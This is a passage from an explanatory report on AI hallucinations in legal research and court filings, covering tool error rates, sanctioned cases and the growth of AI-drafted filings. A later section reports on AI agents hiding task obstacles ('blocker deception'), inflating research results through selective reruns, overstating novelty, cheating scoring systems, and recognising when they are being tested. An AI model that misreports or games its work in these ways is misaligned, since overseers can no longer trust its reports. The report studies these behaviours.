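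| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17% or slightly more |

LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions without retrieval. Retrieval therefore seems to have helped, though the comparison is rough. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led to more guesses. Ask Practical Law AI had a low rate mainly because it left most questions without a complete answer. The answers that the two Thomson Reuters tools did give were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

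Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written 350-word answers and kept its own error rate per word, it would have hallucinated on about 26% of questions. Length could therefore account for roughly half of the gap in their hallucination rates.

The tools failed for different reasons. Poor search contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors, such as taking a party's argument for the court's decision, contributed to 61% of Westlaw's and 28% of Lexis+ AI's. A better language model should help most with reasoning errors, and less when the search misses the right case, unless it also improves the search.

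### The vendors' replies and later tests

The first version of the study tested Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that this was the wrong product, since Ask Practical Law AI searches only a library of guides and checklists. The researchers replied that the company had refused their repeated requests for access to AI-Assisted Research (LawSites, *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates*, 2024). Thomson Reuters then gave them access. AI-Assisted Research answered more questions accurately than Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

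The company answered that its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", as Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) reports. Both results could be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, including some with false premises, and do not present their rates as an estimate for everyday use. Their results refute the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, but a lawyer asking routine questions may have seen fewer errors.

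In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis wrote that it did not promise perfection, only that its linked citations were free of hallucinations. But an answer can be false even when its linked citation is real. In an example from the 2024 preprint by Magesh and colleagues, Lexis+ AI was asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it returned a working link to a real opinion by another judge.

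The figures of 17% to 33% are more than two years old, and the products they describe have since changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) urged caution about them for this reason in April, but UNC Law Library still quoted them in the present tense in June.

The best-known later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, compared ChatGPT with three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) on 200 American legal research questions. All four products scored within four points of one another and did at least as well as a group of lawyers, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The legal tools' clearest advantage was in supporting their answers with authority, where they beat ChatGPT by six points (Mondaq's *README*). But the market leaders did not take part, according to Legal IT Insider's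 *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, and Vals AI reported overall quality scores. The results therefore cannot show whether Westlaw's and Lexis's hallucination rates have fallen since 2024.

### *United States v. Farris*

A 2026 court case shows that a newer tool can still mislead a lawyer who does not check its output. John Farris pleaded guilty to federal charges in Kentucky and appealed the longer sentence he received for leading others in drug trafficking. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload case documents to Westlaw's CoCounsel, which drafted the brief. Howe worked on the draft for six hours, then produced a second brief the same way.

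In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, got its first clue from the name of the file Howe had submitted, "CoCounsel Skill Results". The judges then found three quotations that do not appear in the sources cited for them, though all three sources are real. The briefs also misstated two precedents. They claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *Washington*, when it had upheld the sentence. They cited *Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded doing so.

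Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not verified the draft properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case and referred him for possible discipline. Farris, who had done nothing wrong in the appeal, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

*Farris* only partly fits a shift from invented sources to misrepresented ones. The two misstated precedents are misrepresented sources, but the quotations are fabrications. Even when a cited case is guaranteed to exist, a model can still invent quotations from it. These should be easy to catch, since code can check whether a quotation appears in the stored text of the case. Checking whether a court upheld or reversed a sentence is harder because it requires understanding the decision.

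The case cannot show how often CoCounsel makes such errors, but Demir cites a similar one, *Mercante v. Tarzia*. That October 2026 ruling concerned filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

### Does retrieval replace invented sources with misrepresented ones?

Retrieval is clearly an improvement if it removes invented sources and changes nothing else. Misrepresented sources would then make up a larger share of the errors, but there would be no more of them than before. Retrieval helps less if it turns some inventions into misrepresentations. A model that once made up a precedent for a doubtful argument may now cite the nearest real case instead. Demir's experiment makes this plausible, because the models often picked a real but wrong holding when the right one was missing.

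The effect on finished work depends on how easily people catch each kind of error. Misrepresented sources are harder to catch than invented ones, because a lawyer has to understand the case, check that it is still good law and compare it with the claim. Lexis+ AI once described a California precedent as valid and supported this by citing the decision that had overturned it.

Suppose that checking catches 90% of invented sources but only half of misrepresented ones, and that four of every ten former inventions become misrepresentations.

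| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Invented sources | 10 | 0 |
| Misrepresented sources | 10 | 14 |
| Errors before checking | 20 | 14 |
| Errors that survive checking | 6 | 7 |

In this hypothetical case, retrieval removes 30% of the errors but slightly increases the number that reach the finished work. That number would fall instead if giving the model the text of each case prevented even three of the misreadings it would have made from memory. The evidence favours a fall, since all the legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 when misrepresented sources were counted as hallucinations. Retrieval probably reduces the combined number of errors of both kinds, but it reduces inventions far more.

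Retrieval tools also provide links, which make checking quicker for readers who follow them. Some design choices make checking harder. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool repeat rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software hid citations to decisions marked as bad law, which left the least reliable claims without a source to check.

Court records do not yet settle the question, because the share of cases with misrepresented sources in Charlotin's database shows no steady trend.

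### How many professionals use these tools?

There are few good figures on how many professionals use specialised tools instead of general chatbots. Magesh and colleagues cite surveys from around early 2024 in which 35% of 384 law firms worked with at least one provider of generative AI, and 14% of 1,200 British lawyers used such tools at least weekly. Neither figure separates research tools from chatbots. Court records help little, because about four fifths of the American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database do not identify the specific tool.

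The distinction matters less than it did in 2023, when ChatGPT's free version answered from memory. Tay notes that most chatbots now search the web. But they may not search every time. Even with search switched on, GPT-5 skipped it for 12% of the famous papers in Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment. In those cases it got 85% of the details right, compared with 92% for famous papers overall. Skipping the search would be riskier for an obscure court case, which the model is less likely to remember.

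Web search gives ordinary chatbot users some protection from invented sources, though less than a tool that inserts references from a checked database does. Search became common while models were also gaining knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much each has contributed to the fall in invented references since 2023.

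## How much of the rise comes from more use and from new kinds of users?

Better models and search tools reduce the share of claims that AI fabricates. The number of fabrications that reach courts and journals also depends on how many documents people write with AI and on who those people are.

### How much legal writing involves AI?

Hicks cites an industry report that found most legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools at work. In a Law360 Pulse survey from summer 2026, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier.

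People who have tried AI tools may not use them at work. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people with experience of public defence, the system that provides a lawyer to defendants who cannot pay for one. All 17 had some experience with AI tools, but 59% had never used them professionally. Interviewees described obstacles including cost, office rules, confidentiality and poor results.

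Surveys that ask whether people use AI also become less useful once nearly everyone says yes. A summer associate who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as one who has it draft every memo. The number of users grew by a fifth between the two Law360 surveys, but the number of documents they wrote with AI could have grown much faster.

The share of documents containing AI-written text is a better measure. For *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) randomly sampled 200 federal civil complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector.

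| Year of complaint | Complaints flagged as containing AI text | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 1 of 800 | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 21 of 200 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 36 of 200 | 18.0% |

Georgetown Law objected that Pangram's accuracy test did not include legal text. Pangram flagged only one in 800 of the older complaints, which partly addresses that objection and means false alarms explain little of the rise. This rate doesn't measure how many AI-written complaints Pangram misses, especially after a person has edited them.

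The sample also contains too few complaints from self-represented litigants. It comes from an archive of court documents shared by people who look them up, who are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers. The true shares are therefore probably higher. The Stanford estimates for state courts are higher too. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that more than a third of civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, filed in 2026 in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties show signs of AI use.

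In Shah and Levy's data, complaints containing AI text became 18 times as common between 2023 and early 2026. That multiple is very uncertain because the 2023 figure is based on two documents. The fivefold rise since 2024 is more reliable, and it is large enough to outweigh a substantial fall in the error rate.

### Does cheaper drafting produce more documents?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because people would find more uses for cheaper power. Liu and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper by Chang, apply this "Jevons paradox" to legal drafting. If AI makes each filing cheaper to write, people will file more. The total work of checking citations can then grow even if each draft contains fewer errors.

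Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model how this might happen. A person with a legal claim can hire a lawyer, go to court alone or drop the claim. Let v be the value of the claim, p the lawyer's fee and d the cost, in time and effort, of drafting the documents alone. Let L be the chance of winning with a lawyer and S the smaller chance of winning without one. The expected payoffs are:

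- with a lawyer: L × v − p
- alone: S × v − d
- dropping the claim: 0

Going to court alone is the best choice for claims worth between d/S and (p − d)/(L − S), provided the second number is larger. Suppose a lawyer costs $20,000 (p) and wins 60% of the time (L), while a person alone wins 20% of the time (S) and puts in drafting effort worth $4,000 (d). Going alone is then best for claims worth between $20,000 and $40,000. If AI halves the drafting effort, the range widens to between $10,000 and $45,000. People with claims worth between $40,000 and $45,000 stop hiring lawyers, and claims worth between $10,000 and $20,000, which people used to drop, now reach court.

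Federal court records fit this account. Shah and Levy found that, excluding prisoners' cases, self-represented litigants were involved in an average of 23,210 new civil cases a year from 2005 to 2022. The number rose to 27,370 in 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides stayed roughly level, so most of the increase probably did not come from people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. Nearly all of the increase came from self-represented plaintiffs, and it was largest in types of case that people had often brought without a lawyer before, such as civil rights claims. Self-representation barely rose in patent and securities cases, where drafting the complaint is a small part of the work.

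Growth may have slowed since. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a count of 29,323 for 2026 as of May. If that covers the first seven or eight months of the court system's fiscal year, which starts in October, the full year would reach 44,000 to 50,000, a rise of 6% to 21%, compared with 32% the year before.

Each case also generates more documents. In the second quarter of 2025, a self-represented case produced 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and other recorded events) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. The figure for cases with lawyers rose from 18.2 to 22.5. This increase in documents per case matters more for fabrications than the number of lawsuits does, because motions and briefs usually cite far more case law than complaints.

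The rise may also have causes other than AI. Georgetown Law points out that filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt grew. Self-represented filings also rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012. In 2025 the federal government cut back enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, which may have left more people to sue for themselves.

Zhang and colleagues tried to separate AI from other causes by using prisoners as a comparison group, since few prisoners can use a chatbot. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation rose by 6.6 percentage points more in other civil cases than in prisoners' petitions by fiscal 2025, or by 5.7 points after allowing for earlier trends. The comparison rules out causes that affect everyone in a district, such as a new court procedure, but not credit card debt or weaker consumer protection, which mostly affect people outside prison. AI probably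 caused a good part of the increase, given the increase's timing and its concentration in cases where drafting is the main obstacle, but how much is unknown.

The Jevons effect, in which AI leads people to file lawsuits they otherwise wouldn't, could account for a large share of AI-drafted complaints. In 2025, self-represented cases exceeded their old average by 18,280, or about 7% of all civil cases in Shah and Levy's data. That year, 10.5% of complaints contained detectable AI text. At one extreme, AI could have caused all the extra lawsuits, and they could make up more than half of the complaints with AI text. At the other, all of those complaints could come from lawsuits that people would have brought anyway. The distinction matters for the future because AI's share of complaints can grow less than sixfold from 18%, while the number of documents has no such limit.

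### Are self-represented litigants causing a growing share of incidents?

Entries for both lawyers and self-represented litigants were growing, so counts of lawyers alone don't show whether lawyers are catching up. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) highlighted the Fifth Circuit's statement in February that Charlotin had found 239 American cases involving lawyers. By October, Vaquill counted 587. Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026) split the American entries by year and party in July. Combining those figures with Vaquill's gives lawyers' share for each year.

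| Year of decision | Self-represented litigants | Lawyers | Self-represented share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | about 30 | 18 | about 60% |
| 2025 | 308 | 207 | 60% |
| 2026, to 12 October | about 547 | 361 | 60% |

The 2026 figure for self-represented litigants is Vaquill's total of 885 minus the counts for earlier years. It would be slightly too high if Charlotin added more 2025 decisions after July, but the lawyer count for 2025 hardly changed between July and October. The split between lawyers and self-represented litigants has been flat, so incidents in both groups have grown at about the same pace.

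Self-represented litigants still cause a disproportionate share of recorded incidents. They account for 60% of the incidents but took part in only 16.8% of federal civil cases in 2025, excluding prisoners' cases. On those figures, a case with a self-represented litigant is about seven times as likely to produce a recorded incident as one with lawyers on both sides. The true ratio is probably lower, because Charlotin's database also covers state courts, where many more people represent themselves.

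Two things could explain the gap. Liu and colleagues note that people without lawyers lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases, so they catch fewer fabrications. They may also get more fabrications from the same model. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that people who describe their problem in everyday words, or who start from a popular misconception about the law, give the model an ambiguous question or a false premise. This is plausible, but the paper assumes it without measuring it. Researchers could easily test it by giving a model the same legal problem in a lawyer's words and in a layperson's, then counting the invented citations.

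### Which lawyers, and which self-represented litigants?

Most lawyers in the database work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, decided between June 2023 and early October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. Only 34 cases named the AI tool, and 18 of those involved a version of ChatGPT. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, including one whom courts criticized four times in 30 days.

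These shares do not prove that lawyers in small firms make more errors, because Pfefferkorn did not compare them with small firms' share of court filings. But small firms plausibly have a higher escape rate, because a lawyer working alone has no colleague to check a draft and may not have good research tools. One lawyer whom Cheong and colleagues interviewed could not afford a Westlaw subscription and relied on the free database that came with state bar membership.

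AI also seems to be bringing inexperienced people into court. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed 12,842 complaints that self-represented plaintiffs filed in civil rights cases and a group of other cases under federal statutes. It scored each complaint on three signs of AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse and a varied vocabulary. Some complaints from before ChatGPT's release also scored highly, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted their share from the share after it. Among complaints written without a court form, the difference was 13.9 percentage points.

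| Free-form complaints after ChatGPT's release | High AI score | Lower AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first appearance in the data | 79% | 70% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61% | 54% |

More citations give a model more chances to invent one, though Cohen-Sasson did not check whether the cited cases exist. Because first-time plaintiffs make up a larger share, a few serial litigants are unlikely to have produced most of these complaints. The newcomers are also not mainly the poorest litigants, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs who had their court fees waived fell from 42% to 36% as filings surged.

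The higher dismissal rate may be due to AI encouraging people to bring weak cases, or to judges losing patience with polished complaints that lack substance. Many recent cases are also still open, which could distort the comparison. Shah and Levy found little change in the outcomes of self-represented cases overall.

### Newer authors in science

Inexperienced authors are also more likely to publish invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing such references with other papers from the same field and time. They counted how many papers each last author, often the senior member of a team, had published by the end of 2022 and how many that author published in 2025.

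| Collection | Earlier papers, compared with matched authors | Authors with no earlier papers | Growth in output, relative to matched authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 62% fewer | 32% | 1.9-fold |
| bioRxiv | 63% fewer | 9% | 2.2-fold |
| SSRN | 73% fewer | 51% | 3.1-fold |
| PubMed Central | 27% fewer | 4% | 1.3-fold |

By 2025 the affected authors published about as much as the matched ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI has helped inexperienced or careless researchers write many more papers. If so, the authors most likely to include invented references now supply a larger share of the literature. Authors who know a field well can also spot a nonexistent paper more easily than newcomers can. Invented references were much rarer in papers by larger teams, perhaps because more people read the reference list.

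Some of the growth in output may be unrelated to AI. People with few papers in 2022 were often early in their careers, when output normally rises quickly. Zhao and colleagues matched authors by field and date, but not by career stage.

New authors also account for less of the total than the SSRN figures suggest. Nearly two thirds of the estimated invented references are in PubMed Central, where only 4% of the affected authors had no earlier papers. Warning newcomers would therefore not be enough to solve the problem there.

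### How the average can rise while everyone improves

A change in who uses AI can raise the average error rate even if every group of users gets better results than before. In this hypothetical example, experts and novices write the same number of documents per person.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' error rate | 2% | 1% |
| Novices' error rate | 10% | 6% |
| Novices' share of users | 10% | 60% |
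| Average error rate | 2.8% | 4.0% |

The first average is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%, and the second is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 6% = 4%. The average rises because novices, who have the higher rate, grow from 10% to 60% of users. If they had remained at 10%, the average would have fallen to 1.5%. With the improved rates, the average exceeds its old level once novices make up more than 36% of users.

The example shows that the average error rate can rise even as the tool improves, but the measured shift in federal courts is much smaller than the one in the example. The self-represented share of civil cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%. If self-represented litigants had an error rate of 10% and lawyers 2%, that shift would raise the average from 2.9% to 3.3%. Reducing both groups' error rates by 14% would cancel the increase.

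The mix of people who write with AI could have changed more than the mix of people who go to court. The average error rate would have risen further if self-represented litigants took up AI later than lawyers did, and fallen if lawyers took it up later. The flat 60% share of recorded incidents gives no sign of a large shift since 2025, but one could still have happened if the groups' error rates changed at different speeds. The mix within each group could also have changed, for example from lawyers who tried AI early and understood its faults to lawyers who adopted it because everyone else had.

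### A rough split of the growth in court incidents

Multiplying these estimates shows roughly how much each cause contributed to the growth in recorded American incidents. Langham's totals are 37 for 2024 and 524 for 2025. Subtracting the earlier years from Vaquill's total leaves about 920 for 2026 up to 12 October, or 2.2 times as many per day as in 2025.

| Growth factor | 2024 to 2025 | 2025 to 2026 |
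|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 14 | 2.2 |
| Share of documents with AI text | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Number of documents | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| User mix | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Everything else, including detection | 3.5 | 1.1 |

The first row is the product of the others. The AI share comes from Shah and Levy's data on complaints and assumes that AI use spread equally fast in briefs. The estimate of 25% more documents in 2025 comes from the growth in cases and docket entries. The user-mix factor for that year assumes that self-represented cases are seven times as likely as other cases to produce an incident, and that their share rose from 14.5% to 16.8%. The 2026 figures for documents and user mix are guesses that assume slower growth.

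From 2024 to 2025, more use multiplied incidents by almost four, and everything else multiplied them by another three and a half, so more use explains roughly half of the growth on this multiplicative scale. Changes in the mix of users contributed very little. From 2025 to 2026, more use explains most of the growth.

"Everything else" includes changes in models and in how carefully people check, but better detection and recording probably account for most of it in the first year. Charlotin had to find the 2024 decisions afterwards, whereas other people now help to find new ones. In the 30 May 2026 copy of Charlotin's list, 21 of the newest 50 entries credit an outside source, and 11 of those credit Jesse Schaefer. If models fabricated less in 2025 than in 2024, detection must have improved even more than the table suggests.

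These estimates are very uncertain. Shah and Levy found AI text in only 7 complaints from 2024 and 21 from 2025, so the true growth in AI's share could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to sevenfold. The remaining factor for that year could then be anywhere from 1.5 to 8. Another source of uncertainty is that some of the 2025 decisions concern documents filed in 2024. For the courts, the safest of these results is that user mix played a small role, because explaining even a doubling would require a much larger shift than any in the records.

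More use cannot explain the recent decline. Worldwide, the daily number of recorded decisions fell by about a fifth between the first and third quarters of 2026, and there is no sign that people were writing fewer documents with AI. If AI-assisted filings grew by 20% between the periods when the filings behind those decisions were made, the number of recorded decisions per AI-assisted filing fell by about a third.

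## Do longer and harder tasks cancel the gains?

A two-page letter and a fifty-page brief each count as one document, though the brief usually makes more claims. As AI tools improve, people may give them longer and more obscure work. Errors per finished document would then fall more slowly than errors per claim, or not at all.

Let n be the number of citations in a document and s the share of them that support obscure points. Let f be the error rate on familiar points and o the higher rate on obscure ones. The expected number of fabrications in the document is

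n × ((1 − s) × f + s × o)

Suppose a model invents 0.5% of its citations on familiar points of law and 8% on obscure ones. A brief with 20 citations, two of them on obscure points, contains 0.25 fabrications on average. A new model then halves both error rates, and lawyers respond by asking for 30 citations, nine of them on obscure points. The average rises to 0.41, even though the new model invents citations half as often on both kinds of point.

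### More citations, and less famous ones

The ChatGPT models that Liu and colleagues tested showed signs of both changes. Newer models put more citations in each document and cited less famous cases. The median case that GPT-3.5 cited had itself been cited more than 500 times, while for GPT-4o the median was as low as 105.

Every model received the same prompts, so the newer ones were not given harder tasks. A lawyer can therefore end up with more to check without changing how they use ChatGPT. Because the prompts were the same, however, the experiment cannot show whether people give better models harder tasks.

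The number of citations per document would have had to rise steeply to cancel the improvement since 2023. GPT-5.1's error rate was about a quarter of GPT-3.5's, so its documents would have needed 3.8 times as many citations to contain as many fabrications. The eight models averaged about 11 citations per document, assuming one document per prompt. If GPT-3.5 averaged five, GPT-5.1 would have needed 19, which is possible but would be a large jump.

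GPT-4o did not fabricate more when it cited the least-known cases, so obscurity may mainly be a problem for whoever has to check the citations. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and 2,854 of them, about a tenth, were missing from the free archive CourtListener. Most of the missing citations used the private reference numbers of Westlaw or Lexis. A self-represented litigant who searches the free archive for one of these cases will find nothing, just as they would if the case were invented.

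AI checkers can also mistake real citations for fabricated ones. Liu and colleagues' test set included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them as hallucinated, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. If drafts cite more obscure cases, checking them will take longer and raise more false alarms, even if models fabricate no more citations than before.

### When an agent reports on its own work

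AI agents may open files, run programs and search the web unattended before reporting what they did, and the person who set the task often reads only the report. Anyone with database access can look up a citation, but checking an agent's claim that it ran an experiment may mean running it again. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, quoted in Jack Clark's newsletter on AI research, consider a confident wrong number worse than honest uncertainty because "nobody downstream can tell the difference".

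An agent sometimes cannot finish a task, for example because a file it needs is missing. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests, the two new models left such obstacles unmentioned more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this behaviour "blocker deception". Leaving out an obstacle is not always a fabrication, but it can lead a reader to believe in a result that does not exist.

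OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions, so the models are evidently able to report obstacles but often don't by default. People who use the same models outside Codex may have to write such instructions themselves.

On most other alignment tests, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes little comfort from this, because the challenges models face are expected to grow and a model that only matches its predecessor's scores would be falling behind.

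*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes misleading reports from a much longer task. Epoch AI, a research group, asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with a method that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable's achieved no gain.

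Both agents nevertheless reported inflated results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and benefited from the lucky ones. Their working notes show that both recognised this would falsely raise their scores. Fable's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both also overstated how new their methods were.

More computing time makes this kind of exaggeration easier. If a useless method's scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many runs there were.

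The scores were real, and Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" about the methods. The closest parallel is a misrepresented source. The experiment covered only one research problem, so it cannot show how often agents exaggerate in general.

### Do errors grow with the length of the task?

Nobody seems to have published research comparing how often AI systems fabricate on short and long tasks. The nearest research measures whether they succeed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are quickly getting better at skills useful for AI research and that this progress is becoming harder to measure.

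Failure matters here because an agent that finishes its task has no failure to hide. Roughly,

share of false reports = share of tasks failed × share of failures not admitted

Suppose an agent hides a tenth of its failures. If people give it tasks that it completes 95% of the time, 0.5% of its reports will be false. If they always give it tasks that it fails half the time, 5% will be false. If users then move straight on to harder tasks that a better model also fails half the time, the rate will stay at 5% unless that model reports its failures more honestly. Harder work could therefore cancel the gains completely, which makes OpenAI's finding about hidden obstacles more worrying than a small change on two tests might seem.

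*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) gives some idea of what goes wrong when tasks get longer. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to work on the questions behind two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions, and the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. The agents had trouble backing out of dead ends and drifted away from their instructions. These are research failures rather than fabrications, but they are the kind an agent may gloss over.

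The other study is Liu and colleagues' test of AI citation checking, in which GPT-5 could take up to 30 steps per excerpt. The median excerpt contained only two citations, yet GPT-5 reached the limit on 29.5% of excerpts. Running out of steps accounted for 37% of the faults it missed in the three categories the researchers examined. Whole briefs are far longer, and the longest the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations. A higher limit would solve part of this problem but cost more to run, and GPT-5 also wasted many steps repeating failed searches.

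### Can better agents keep up?

Agents can also use extra time to check their own work. An agent that has an hour to write a brief can look up every case it cites, whereas a chatbot answering from memory cannot. The extra time helps the user if the agent spends some of it checking and reports what it finds.

Some recent models also cheat very little. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a December test in which the AI safety company Gray Swan gave agents 25 scenarios where they could fool the scoring system instead of doing the job properly. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many higher-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

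These results are compatible with the finding about hidden obstacles, since an agent can avoid tampering with a test and still fail to mention that a file was missing. The low rates may also understate how often models misbehave, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. For this reason, Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, considered low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence, according to Transformer, a news site about AI. GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of recognising tests.

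### How often do people get citations wrong?

A good model given a harder task may be doing work that a person would have got wrong. Whether harm rises therefore depends on how many errors people make in the same work, which researchers have rarely measured.

Liu and colleagues planted false citations in excerpts from the 2012–2021 briefs, which were written before lawyers had ChatGPT. GPT-5 also flagged faults that they had not planted, and seventeen of these turned out to be human errors in the original briefs.

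| Mistake in the original brief | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled case name | 7 | "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe* |
| Inexact quotation | 5 | "so theoretical and broad" for "so abstract and sweeping" |
| Wrong volume number | 3 | 587 U.S. 460 for 567 U.S. 460 |
| Wrong page number | 2 | page 67 for page 68 |

None of the 17 is an invented case. The researchers could not find three other citations on Westlaw, but they were not confident that those cases were invented.

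The three wrong volume numbers and the three untraceable cases are the only mistakes that resemble what Liu and colleagues counted as hallucinations in ChatGPT's drafts. The excerpts contain about 4,200 citations, or about 1,300 if GPT-5 read only the portion set aside for testing. Six mistakes would put the human error rate at roughly 0.1% to 0.5%, perhaps slightly more because GPT-5 will have missed some. The best GPT-4o release had a rate of 1.23%, and GPT-5.1 had 6.57%.

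The lawyers did better than the chatbots, but the comparison favours them because somebody had presumably proofread their finished briefs, while nobody had checked the chatbot drafts. A lawyer who caught nine out of ten fabrications in a GPT-4o draft would be left with a fabrication rate of about 0.12%, which matches the best estimate for the older briefs. With GPT-5.1, the same effort would leave a rate of 0.66%. Liu and colleagues also chose appeal briefs because they expected high-quality citations, so ordinary filings probably contained more mistakes.

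Human mistakes of this kind usually do less damage too. A reader can work out which case a misspelled name refers to, but an invented precedent may support a point no court has ever accepted. People invented cases before ChatGPT too. Liu and colleagues cite a 2009 decision from Puerto Rico about a made-up citation, but describe such incidents as rare.

Comparisons of AI with people on work other than citations have mixed results. In Vals AI's 2025 test, AI tools answered legal research questions at least as well as a group of lawyers. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, using the standards they expect of people. The leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Employees sometimes fall short of those standards too, so this score does not necessarily mean the models did worse than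 people would.

Many new users would not have done the work without AI, so their AI errors don't replace errors they would have made themselves. For example, someone who would not have sued without a chatbot would have filed no brief, so every fabrication in their filings adds to the total.

### Is the work getting harder fast enough?

Longer and harder tasks probably won't cancel the gains for citations in ordinary documents. At the language conferences Sakai and colleagues studied, the average reference list grew by only about 2% in a year. In Cohen-Sasson's court data, complaints that looked AI-written had 36% more citations per 1,000 words than other complaints. Even if every document became that much denser in citations, a 27% cut in the error rate would offset the increase. Recent models have improved far more than that on literature reviews, where Queen and Zou found they rarely invent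 references.

If people's questions become more obscure, that could offset more of the improvement, because models still do badly when the right case is missing, as Demir's experiment showed. There is no public data on whether this is happening, but AI companies could find out from their usage records.

The argument is most plausible for agents, whose tasks can grow from minutes to days. Their reports have not become steadily more honest, and the share of failures they conceal in everyday work is unknown. Harder work could offset improvements in agents, but the evidence so far doesn't show that it has. Researchers could test this by adapting METR's method. They would give successive models tasks of known length, from 15 minutes to several days, and check both whether the work succeeded and whether the final report was true. Having people do the same tasks would provide the missing human comparison.

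## Do people and software catch the errors that remain?

Fabrications in AI drafts do most of their damage when nobody catches them in time. The share that people and software miss therefore matters as much as how often models fabricate, and that share could rise as people come to trust better models.

### Why people miss rare errors

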